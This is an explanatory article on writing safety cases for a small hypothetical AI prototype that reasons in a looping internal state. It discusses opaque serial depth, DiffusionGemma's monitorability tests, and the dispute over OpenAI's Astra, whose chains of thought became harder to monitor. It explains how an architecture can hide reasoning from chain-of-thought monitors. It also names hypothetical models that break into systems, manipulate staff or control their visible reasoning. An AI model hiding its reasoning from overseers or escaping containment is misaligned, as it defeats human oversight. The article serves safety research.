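# Safety cases for small prototypes of unfamiliar AI architectures

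## What a safety case is, and why a first experiment is a hard subject for one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually for a regulator who must decide whether to allow operation. In recent years AI developers and governments have taken up the idea, mostly for large language models that are about to be released. A safety case is harder to write for a small experimental model with an unfamiliar internal design, because whoever approves the experiment wants to know how the model will behave before it is built, and the developer is building it to find that out.

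### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the people who decide. Readers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

In a safety case for a passenger lift in an office building, the top claim might be that the lift is safe enough to carry up to eight people. The claim covers only this building, with this maximum load and a service visit every six months. Sub-claims support the top claim. The ropes hold a full car with a wide margin. If the ropes break anyway, a brake grips the guide rails and stops the car. The landing doors stay locked unless the car is behind them. Each sub-claim has its own evidence, such as strength calculations for the ropes, records of brake tests and an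 inspection of the door locks.

The writer of a safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why a brake test on one afternoon is a guide to the brake's condition in five years. Some writers leave this step out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes an AI example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks came with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

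The last part is the defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. A brake test with an empty lift car is weak evidence about a full one. If the ropes were replaced after their certificate was issued, the certificate doesn't cover the new ropes. If a tenant starts moving safes in the lift, the case no longer applies, however good the ropes are, because the engineer's argument didn't cover that use. A careful developer looks for defeaters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the failure of a well-motivated attack team as evidence for safety, but only if the developer also shows that the team was good enough for its failure to be informative.

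Several other kinds of document resemble a safety case. A test report records what the testers did and what happened, but a report on the brake test does not settle whether anyone should ride in the lift. A system card, which AI developers publish alongside a new model, combines many such results with a description of the model and its safeguards, but it need not contain any claim that a bad result would overturn. A company risk report may well contain the kind of argument a safety case needs, but it usually covers the developer's whole range of models and practices, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from a company's safety framework, which is its general policy on dangerous capabilities. A safety case must explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the developer followed it.

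A safety case also differs from a mathematical proof, whose conclusion follows from its axioms and stays proved. The premises of a safety case concern steel, software and staff habits, and a new fact can overturn its conclusion. A proof can still serve as evidence inside a case. The top claim is only that the system is "safe enough", meaning that the risk falls below a stated level. In their illustrative case for a large AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.

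### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). As part of a move away from detailed rules, the regulator would set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant better, would have to argue that its own methods met it. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. Aviation and defence use safety cases too. The most recent British adopters are the owners and builders of high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Critics point to cases that became mere paperwork and to the thin evidence that the method prevents accidents.

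The use of safety cases for general-purpose AI dates largely from 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the available arguments into four families that later authors have mostly kept. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. In an argument from containment and oversight, which they call "control", the developer claims that barriers and monitoring would prevent serious harm even if the system tried to cause it. In an argument from trustworthy behaviour, the developer accepts that the system could cause serious harm but claims that it reliably will not. The fourth family, deference to the judgment of credible AI advisers, is meant for systems much too powerful for the other three. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in this order as their systems become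 more powerful.

Most of this early work was about the decision to release a model. Both founding papers mention only in passing that a safety case could also inform a decision about training. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think this focus on release is a serious mistake. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is scrapped. An aircraft is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft did not crash, and the bird-strike test is one check among many. A developer who examines a finished model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe has skipped most of the safety work. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider, among other things, the risk of a novel architecture before development begins, and their example is a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

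### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The policies of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now address risk earlier in a model's life. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needed safeguards before deployment, and only models at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

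OpenAI went further on September 28, 2026, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. The Indian Express reported that, on the technical side, OpenAI wants developers to stop rewarding models for cheating on their training tasks, to attack their own sandboxes (the sealed computing environments in which models run) and to keep records of model activity that nobody can alter. On the operational side, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior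 managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety argument, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI does not claim that its documentation already amounts to a safety case. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That seems right by definition, whatever the merits of the individual measures,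 because a list of good practices becomes a safety case only when someone uses it to argue that a particular outcome will follow.

Still, OpenAI and Anthropic now both treat training itself as something that may have to wait for safety work. By November, OpenAI had made safety cases one of its internal processes and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and from there to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on November 30 Anthropic postponed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

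### The example prototype

All of this concerns the largest models, which closely resemble earlier models that developers have already trained and studied. A small model with a new design has no such predecessors. The system described next, the example prototype, is hypothetical, and its numbers are there to keep the reasoning concrete.

It is a text model that reasons in a looping internal state. Today's reasoning models typically write out intermediate steps as text, known as the chain of thought, and a person or a monitoring program can read it. The example prototype does its intermediate work by passing a large array of numbers through the same layers again and again, and it produces text only at the end. The developer hopes to learn whether the design reasons well, and what else it does. Before building anything, the developer commits to these limits, the stated constraints:

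| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) |
| Training | At most 10^22 arithmetic operations |
| Data | Filtered to remove security and laboratory biology |
| Network | No connection |
| Learning | None after training ends |
| Duration of a run | One hour |
| Access | Five named staff |
| Lifetime | Weights (the trained parameters) deleted after twelve weeks, unless reviewers agree to an extension |

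The large model in the illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues has a trillion parameters and uses 10^26 training operations. The example prototype has a thousandth of the parameters and uses at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Those ratios are reassuring if ability depends on size in the new design roughly as it does in the old ones, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### The circle

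The difficulty with approving the experiment takes three premises to state.

1. The developer needs to test the prototype because nobody knows how it behaves.
2. Permission to run the test requires evidence about how the prototype behaves.
3. Evidence about how the prototype behaves comes from testing it.

Together, the premises imply that nobody could get permission for a first test. But engineers in other fields do run first tests, sometimes with good reason to think them safe, so at least one premise must be too strong.

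The first is hard to dispute, because a developer who already knew how the looping design behaved would have little reason to build it.

The third premise is too strong, since some evidence can come from similar or smaller systems. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This is sensible for a very large run, but each smaller run needs a justification too, and eventually there is a run with no smaller one to provide evidence for it. The developer of the example prototype could begin with a model a tenth of the size, which would probably be wise, but the looping design would still be new when the developer first ran it.

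The second premise conflates knowing how the system will behave with having good reason to think that the experiment will not cause serious harm. The approver needs the latter. Knowing the system's behaviour is one way to get it, and may be the main way for a system that has already been released, but it is not the only way. An engineer who fits a brake to a lift does not have to know when or why the ropes will break. The brake has to hold the car when they do, and the engineer can test it without waiting for the ropes to break.

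The safety case has to justify the claim that the experiment, within its stated limits, cannot do serious harm even if the system behaves badly. "Cannot" is used here as it is in engineering, where some risk always remains and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. This claim is much narrower than "this architecture is safe". Twelve uneventful weeks with the prototype would not show that a looping model with a trillion parameters was safe to build. If the developer connects the prototype to a network, or trains it for ten times as long, the argument no longer applies and the developer needs a new one. Buhl and colleagues include the same rule in their illustrative case, which allows for a stated amount of later improvement in the model and requires a new case beyond that.

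Stated this way, the claim cannot be supported by an argument from trustworthy behaviour. Such an argument, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, needs reliable evaluations of the system in a wide variety of circumstances, and none exist before a first run. That leaves arguments from inability and containment. OpenAI describes a similar choice for its own research stage, where it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach and do because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also concluded from a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

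Inability arguments do not fully escape this circle, because they normally need tests too. In the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give, a team of attackers works out how the system might cause a catastrophe, designs tasks that any such plan would require, and shows that the system fails those tasks even after extra training aimed at them. The last step needs a trained model, but before training the developer has only a design and a list of limits to argue from. Containment arguments have a weaker form of the same problem. They assume that the system will pursue the most harmful strategy available to it, so they do not need to predict how it will behave, but whether the barriers hold still depends on how capable it is.

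The developer therefore no longer needs a full description of the prototype's behaviour, but still needs an upper limit on its abilities. That limit can be generous. For example, the developer can suppose that the prototype is hostile and as able as a much larger ordinary model, and then ask whether the barriers would still hold. Even a generous limit of this sort relies on figures from ordinary models, though, and the looping design may not resemble them closely enough for those figures to apply.

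## What an unfamiliar architecture does to existing safety evidence

Almost everything a developer could cite in favour of the example prototype comes from models that do not loop. Whether that evidence still counts depends on the architecture, meaning the whole pattern of computation a model carries out when it runs, including any loops and any memory it keeps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this broad sense. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, has the same basic network as the ordinary model Gemma 4, so a description of the layers alone would not distinguish them. The difference is in how the network runs. Gemma 4 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right, while DiffusionGemma starts with a whole block of random tokens and revises all of it repeatedly.

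For a safety case, an architecture is unfamiliar to the extent that evidence about older systems no longer supports claims about the new one. Reordering some operations so that a model runs faster on a particular chip changes the design but leaves nearly all the earlier evidence valid. Looping a model's internal numbers back into its first layer may take only a few lines of code, but it lets the model work through a problem without writing anything down. The same design can be unfamiliar for one claim and familiar for another. Looping does not affect the claim that the example prototype has no network connection, because that claim rests on cables and hardware.

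### Where the older evidence stops applying

The developer of the example prototype would probably argue first from its small size. The number of parameters is a fair guide to how much work an ordinary model does for each token, but not a looping model, because ten passes through the same layers do ten times the work with the same parameters. The count of training operations is a better guide, since it includes every pass made during training, but the new design may get more out of each operation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If a 90% saving applied to training, the prototype's 10^22 operations could achieve as much as 10^23 in an ordinary model. That is still a thousandth of the 10^26 in the illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, so the argument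 from size still holds, though less strongly. But an untried design could save more than the few published designs that have been measured.

Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Testers have had time to learn how to get the best performance from ordinary reasoning models, including which prompts to use, how much extra training to give and how long a chain of thought to allow. This is known as elicitation. In the example prototype, the amount of thinking depends on the number of passes, and nobody knows yet how many passes help or what extra training would teach the model to use them. DiffusionGemma is a mild example. It can run for 48 revision steps but usually stops after 12 to 16, and Engels and colleagues had no setting for how long it thought before answering. If elicitation is poor, a safety case based on a low score may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability.

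Reading the chain of thought depends more directly on the architecture. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, sends its input up through a fixed stack of layers, probably about 100 in the leading models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem needs more steps than the stack provides, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and start again at the bottom with that text as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a central reason for reading chains of thought, since on hard enough tasks the model has to write out at least part of its reasoning where a monitor can see it. The argument relies on text being the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and a loop in the architecture provides another.

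Interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal numbers into something a person can understand, also rely on assumptions. The logit lens, for instance, applies the model's own output stage to numbers from partway through the computation to see which words they would produce. This makes sense only if those numbers already resemble the ones behind the final words, and training a looping model may do nothing to preserve that resemblance. Some tools do transfer. Engels and colleagues cite work in which a method developed for transformers located a known mechanism in Mamba, a recurrent design. But a tool can also fail unnoticed by returning sensible words that capture only a small part of the information, so somebody has to measure how much it misses.

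Lists of known failures go out of date too. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. It wrote 9, filled in the reasoning, and then changed the answer to 8. In other cases it settled on an answer before the reasoning had converged and could not easily change it afterwards. An ordinary model never revises a token once it is written, so people who test ordinary models have had no reason to look for this fault.

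### Architecture, training, data and scale

A model can become harder to read without any change to its architecture. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) listed four threats to the chain of thought. Three involve no such change: the text could drift away from legible English, and training could put pressure on it directly or affect it indirectly. The fourth, that designers could move the reasoning into the model's internal numbers, is a change of architecture.

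OpenAI has since tried to separate the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026). The paper reports that models that predicted text more accurately after the first stage of training could reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI describes its measurements of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It still concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

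The distinction matters in a safety case because each kind of novelty undermines different evidence. A new architecture casts doubt on claims about what the design makes possible, some of which a developer can examine before training. A new training method casts doubt on claims about what a model tends to do within its design. New data changes the model's knowledge, and greater scale casts doubt on any claim based on the failures of smaller models. The example prototype is small and its filtered data only mildly unusual, so the architecture is the most likely cause of any odd behavior, but not the only possible one. To isolate the effect of looping, the developer would have to train an ordinary model on the same data, by the same method and with the same number of operations. Engels and colleagues came close to such a comparison, because DiffusionGemma is adapted from a particular Gemma 4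 model.

### Opaque serial depth

Every model does some computation that nobody reads, so an approver learns little from the claim that a loop "hides reasoning". *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a measure of how much of this computation there is. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step.

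1. Draw the computation as a graph. Each node is a simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and arrows carry the results to the nodes that need them. A model that writes a long answer appears in the graph once for every token, with the output of each copy feeding into the next.
2. Mark the nodes that a person can read. The prompt and the final answer always count. In an ordinary model, so does every token of the chain of thought.
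3. Start from each marked node and follow the arrows until they reach another marked node, counting the operations on the way. The longest such path gives the depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple cut-off function, which takes two successive steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, which takes one step because the multiplications can happen at once. It then adds the four results in two steps, first adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two sums. Applying the cut-off takes one more step, for a total of four. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, without a cut-off, which takes three steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

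Operations done in parallel count as a single step, so a layer may carry out a million multiplications at once and add only one to the depth. The measure is meant to capture reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, as in working out a plan. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems need many such steps, however many processors share the work.

Depth is formally a property of the function a network computes. Many different graphs can compute the same function, so its depth is defined as that of the shallowest graph within a size limit. The limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any model look shallow. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest graph, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, an older Google model, the bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger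 version has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Changing the design can have a much larger effect. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the length of the text in tokens, and D the number of values the model keeps for each token.

| Design | What can stay unreadable | How the depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One pass through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
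| Recurrent network | A hidden state that moves from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | An internal state that returns to the first layer N times | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | Anything the model stored earlier | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The example prototype is in the same category as latent chain of thought. Its depth is proportional to the number of passes it makes, so halving its passes would reduce its unread reasoning much more than halving its parameters.

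Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds from a model's code, whether or not the model has been trained. The bound is about 28% above their careful hand calculations. The hard part is deciding which nodes to mark as readable. They acknowledge that no formal definition of readability exists and suggest two ways to judge it. A tester can check whether someone who sees only a node's contents can answer questions about the model's reasoning. Alternatively, the developer can examine how training shaped the node. If training mostly pushed it to imitate human writing, its contents probably mean what they appear to mean.

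### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1

The June 2026 study of DiffusionGemma shows how much the calculated depth depends on that judgment. Each revision step passes on the current block of tokens, which anyone can read, and a long list of numbers for each position in the block, which encodes a weighted mixture of the words the model is considering there. If these numbers count as unreadable, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 steps, and Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the matching Gemma 4 model's 21,235. If the numbers count as readable, the path ends after a single step and the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The larger figure is a worst case, and with the usual 12 to 16 steps it would be about a third as large.

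To test whether the numbers could be considered readable, the team removed most of the information in them. They ran the model on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks while reducing the mixture at every step to a few candidate words per position. Keeping only the eight most likely words was enough to match the original model's scores, as was keeping only the words to which the model gave a probability above 0.03. The model therefore did not need the rest of the information for these tasks.

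The surviving words could still have been a kind of code, so the team looked at which words they were. They ran 800 prompts from real users and compared the candidates at each step with the finished text. Under the 0.03 rule, even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of the candidates matched or resembled a word in the finished text no more than ten positions away, so they were mostly early guesses at the answer. Under the eight-word rule, many candidates had no such match, especially in the late steps, when the model gave almost all the probability to one word and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues still count those seven as a concern because they could not rule out that some reasoning passed through them.

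They also ran tests that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In a typical test, a second model reads what the first one wrote and judges, for instance, whether a hint in the prompt changed the answer. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable. Engels and colleagues note that DiffusionGemma writes long answers in several blocks, working from left to right between blocks like any other model, which may account for part of the result. A larger gap for a safety case is that DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one openly available test that looks for actual misconduct, so the comparison includes no case where a monitor had to catch it misbehaving.

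Readable snapshots also don't explain how the model got from one to the next. In one experiment, the team asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a term ended in 3. In some runs, the model wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was essential to the reasoning, but only a monitor with access to the intermediate steps could have detected it.

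Engels and colleagues warn against extending their result to future models that reason in internal numbers. The result relies on a calculation in every step of DiffusionGemma that pulls its internal numbers towards the model's vocabulary. A model without that calculation, or one trained heavily with rewards only for correct results, might have far more opaque internal states. The description of the example prototype includes no such calculation. More importantly, the fall from 28.6 to 1.1 came from experiments on a finished model, and the prototype's developer has to make an argument before the prototype is finished. Until somebody runs the same experiments on the trained prototype, the developer should write the safety case on the assumption that the looping state is unreadable.

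### A version for use before training

The safety research organisation Redwood Research has turned that cautious assumption into a rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from November, keep the longest-path idea and replace the open judgment about readable nodes with fixed conditions. A node counts as a readable break in the path if all of these hold:

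- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that node. Text qualifies, and so do code and images.
- The node can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that first stage of learning. New private symbols or lists of numbers disqualify it.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data, for example as an encoding of its internal state.
- Training has not adjusted the model by passing correction signals back through the node, as it does between the layers inside a network.

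An assessor can check all of this from the architecture, the training plan and how the developer intends to run the model, so the depth can be settled before training starts.

By design, the measure does not capture most of what later training does. The depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, or if the developer trains the model to write shorter chains of thought or trains it on another model's outputs. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation to get a number that people can calculate in advance and agree on, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability. In a safety case, a low figure therefore supports only the claim that the design forces long reasoning to pass through text. The developer needs other evidence that the text is legible and honest.

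DiffusionGemma still counts as deep under this rule, because a path runs from step to step through the lists of numbers, which are not tokens. Sheffield and colleagues know of the Google DeepMind experiments and consider such work worthwhile, but they doubt that interpretability can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect interpretability to become less effective as models grow. So the two groups disagree mainly about whether a successful experiment on one model should change its official depth, and less about the facts.

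For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly L × (4 log d + log S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose the example prototype has 20 layers with a width of 2,048 (about a billion parameters in a standard design) and handles texts of 32,768 tokens. One pass then has a depth of 20 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,520. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If all the prototype's layers repeat, each pass adds 1,520, so it would exceed that figure on its twelfth pass, with a depth of 18,240.

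The stated constraints limit the length of a run but not the number of passes. If a pass took a hundredth of a second, the prototype could make 360,000 of them in an hour, for a depth of more than 500 million. That depth alone wouldn't make the prototype clever, since a billion-parameter model might stop making progress after the first few dozen passes. But with so much depth available, the developer can't use the ordinary argument that hard reasoning has to show up in the text, and the safety case should state the number of passes alongside the number of parameters. The depth can also grow with every token if the passes share the stored data that a transformer uses to look back at earlier text.

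### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026. On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model would reveal less of its thinking because of a technique that improved its performance. The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Kahn explains that only one block of layers repeats. Unlike the example prototype, Astra still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. Looping is commercially attractive because it gets better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

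OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model, but did not deny that Astra loops. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning.

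Pachocki's figure rules out anything like the example prototype, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Sheffield and colleagues point out that open models are barely deeper than they were at the time of GPT-4, and that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They think even a doubling through looping would match years of ordinary growth in depth.

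Two days after the report, OpenAI released the model and published its own test results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Most of the difference from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Some were empty or nearly empty. When the two models' chains were equally long, most of the gap disappeared, but it remained in one test about destructive actions and another about health questions. A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Astra could also do much more without a chain of thought. OpenAI cites an AISI estimate that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold.

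Whether looping caused any of this is unsettled. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decrease to more intelligent models, not to architecture changes. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over the contents of its chain of thought. But most of the measured gap came from short or missing chains of thought, which that statement does not cover. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but consider the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth. In November, OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which makes such a contribution more plausible. However, it found the same for better early training, and a tenfold gain is a lot to attribute to a model being two or three times as deep. To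 resolve this, outsiders would need a comparison between Astra and a similar model without the loop, and only OpenAI could make one.

Several critics were less worried about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked for an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. This concern applies even if Astra itself is perfectly readable, because a company that has built a loop can increase the number of passes without redesigning anything, and twice the depth of GPT-4 is not a natural stopping point.

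OpenAI has since become less confident in monitoring chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons, none of them architectural. Models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better early training makes them smarter without written reasoning. The research of November 10 added architecture as another cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes it as reporting that chain-of-thought monitoring was weaker again in some tests. Pachocki had also promised more details of Astra's architecture, but when Sheffield and colleagues discussed the model in November,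 they were still relying on press reports and his factor of two.

### Disclosure of research prototypes

A single ratio on social media is a poor basis for judging a design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 10, 2026) recommends that companies instead regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with outsiders verifying the figures. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough to do this without seeing the architecture itself. Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability and publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and how they weigh performance against readability.

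Redwood Research suggests a second measurement, which tests ability directly. A company would measure how well a model performs without a chain of thought, after extra training to bring out its best performance, and compare that with the model's overall ability. If a new design improves performance without a chain of thought much more than it improves overall ability, relative to earlier models, it is probably moving reasoning out of the visible text. This comparison could identify a model that makes unusually good use of a modest depth, which can't be detected from the depth figure alone.

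The proposal covers internal research prototypes as well as released models, if they are general-purpose and at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research gives two reasons for including prototypes. Public understanding of monitorability has to keep up with research on new designs, and a company can abandon an unreadable architecture more easily before it has built products on it. Both reasons apply to some extent to much smaller experiments, but a model with 1 billion parameters would almost certainly fall below the capability threshold. The developer of the example prototype could still publish its depth per pass and the largest number of passes it will allow. Both figures are known before training and reveal little about how the design works.

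## Limits that are meant to make the prototype harmless

If the safety case has to treat the looping state as unreadable, the developer cannot argue that a monitor would catch the prototype planning something harmful. The developer can still argue that the prototype is too weak to do serious harm, whatever it plans. This is the inability argument, and here it has three premises:

1. Serious harm requires certain capabilities.
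2. The stated constraints keep the prototype below those capabilities.
3. The constraints will hold for as long as the prototype exists.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses cyberattacks to show how a developer can make the first premise specific. It describes each route to harm by its attacker, method and target, such as a technically minded amateur who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then concentrates on the easiest routes, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The prototype has no public users, so its list of routes would be short. A member of staff or a thief might ask it for help with an attack or a weapon, or the prototype might break into other systems or manipulate the staff without being asked. The list covers only the routes somebody has thought of.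 For new kinds of cyberattack, the paper relies on the developer watching for them after release and withdrawing the model quickly, which is easier with one machine in a laboratory than with a public product.

Clymer and colleagues include the third premise in their standard argument, which requires the system to stay incapable even if it learns or somebody modifies it. The premise is easy to break by accident, for instance when a researcher resumes training for a weekend or attaches a new tool. Theft is worse, because the limits on network access and run length apply only while the developer has control. The limits on size, training and data shape the weights, so a thief would start with the same weak model. Clymer and colleagues define an inability argument as one that would hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction, so only the limits on size, training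 and data can support such an argument.

The second premise needs the most evidence, and it depends on what each limit actually restricts.

### What each limit restricts

The limit of 1 billion parameters restricts how much the prototype can store. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) trained a looping model of about this size at Meta, with 1.3 billion parameters and roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of the parameters. They compared it with a non-looping model that had 2.9 billion parameters and used the same number of training operations. With four passes, the looping model solved 41.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, against 42.9% for the larger model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 27.1% against 39.8%. Looping made up for the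 missing parameters in reasoning but not in knowledge, so an approver can infer a fair amount from a parameter limit about what the prototype can know, but much less about how well it can reason.

The limit on training operations restricts how much computation shapes the weights. It is easy to check, which is one reason some laws use the same measure. An ordinary model with N parameters needs about 6 × N × D operations to train on D tokens, so 10^22 operations are enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. If the prototype makes ten passes for every token, the same number of operations covers about 170 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, estimates that the best training budget for an ordinary model of this size is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, and that 10^22 suits a model nearly ten times as large.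 An ordinary model would therefore get diminishing returns from most of the prototype's budget. The looping model might not, because its repeated passes make it behave like a larger model, and the limit does not restrict how much ability it gains from each operation.

The limit on data removes security and laboratory biology, but as written it would allow training on text from a much stronger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A count of the small model's operations leaves out those used to train the larger one, so the developer of the example prototype should either exclude such text or stop treating 10^22 operations as all the compute behind the prototype's abilities. Better ordinary data can also make a model more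 capable for the same number of operations. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found, in experiments using up to 10^19 operations, that improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 were worth a twelvefold increase in compute, compared with a 3.7-fold increase for improvements in model design and training recipes.

The only constraint on tools is that the prototype has no network connection. The constraints do not mention local tools, such as a program that runs code the prototype has written, so the safety case should state that the prototype only takes in and outputs text. Even then, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a lack of tools or access becomes weaker evidence as systems become more autonomous, because a very capable system might obtain them without anyone intending it. The limit on tools therefore needs to be combined with the other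 limits, which are meant to keep the prototype weak, and with barriers that still hold if those limits fail.

If staff save the looping state at the end of one run and load it at the start of the next, 24 one-hour runs make a one-day run, so the developer needs to erase the state after every run. The one-hour limit also doesn't restrict how many copies run at the same time.

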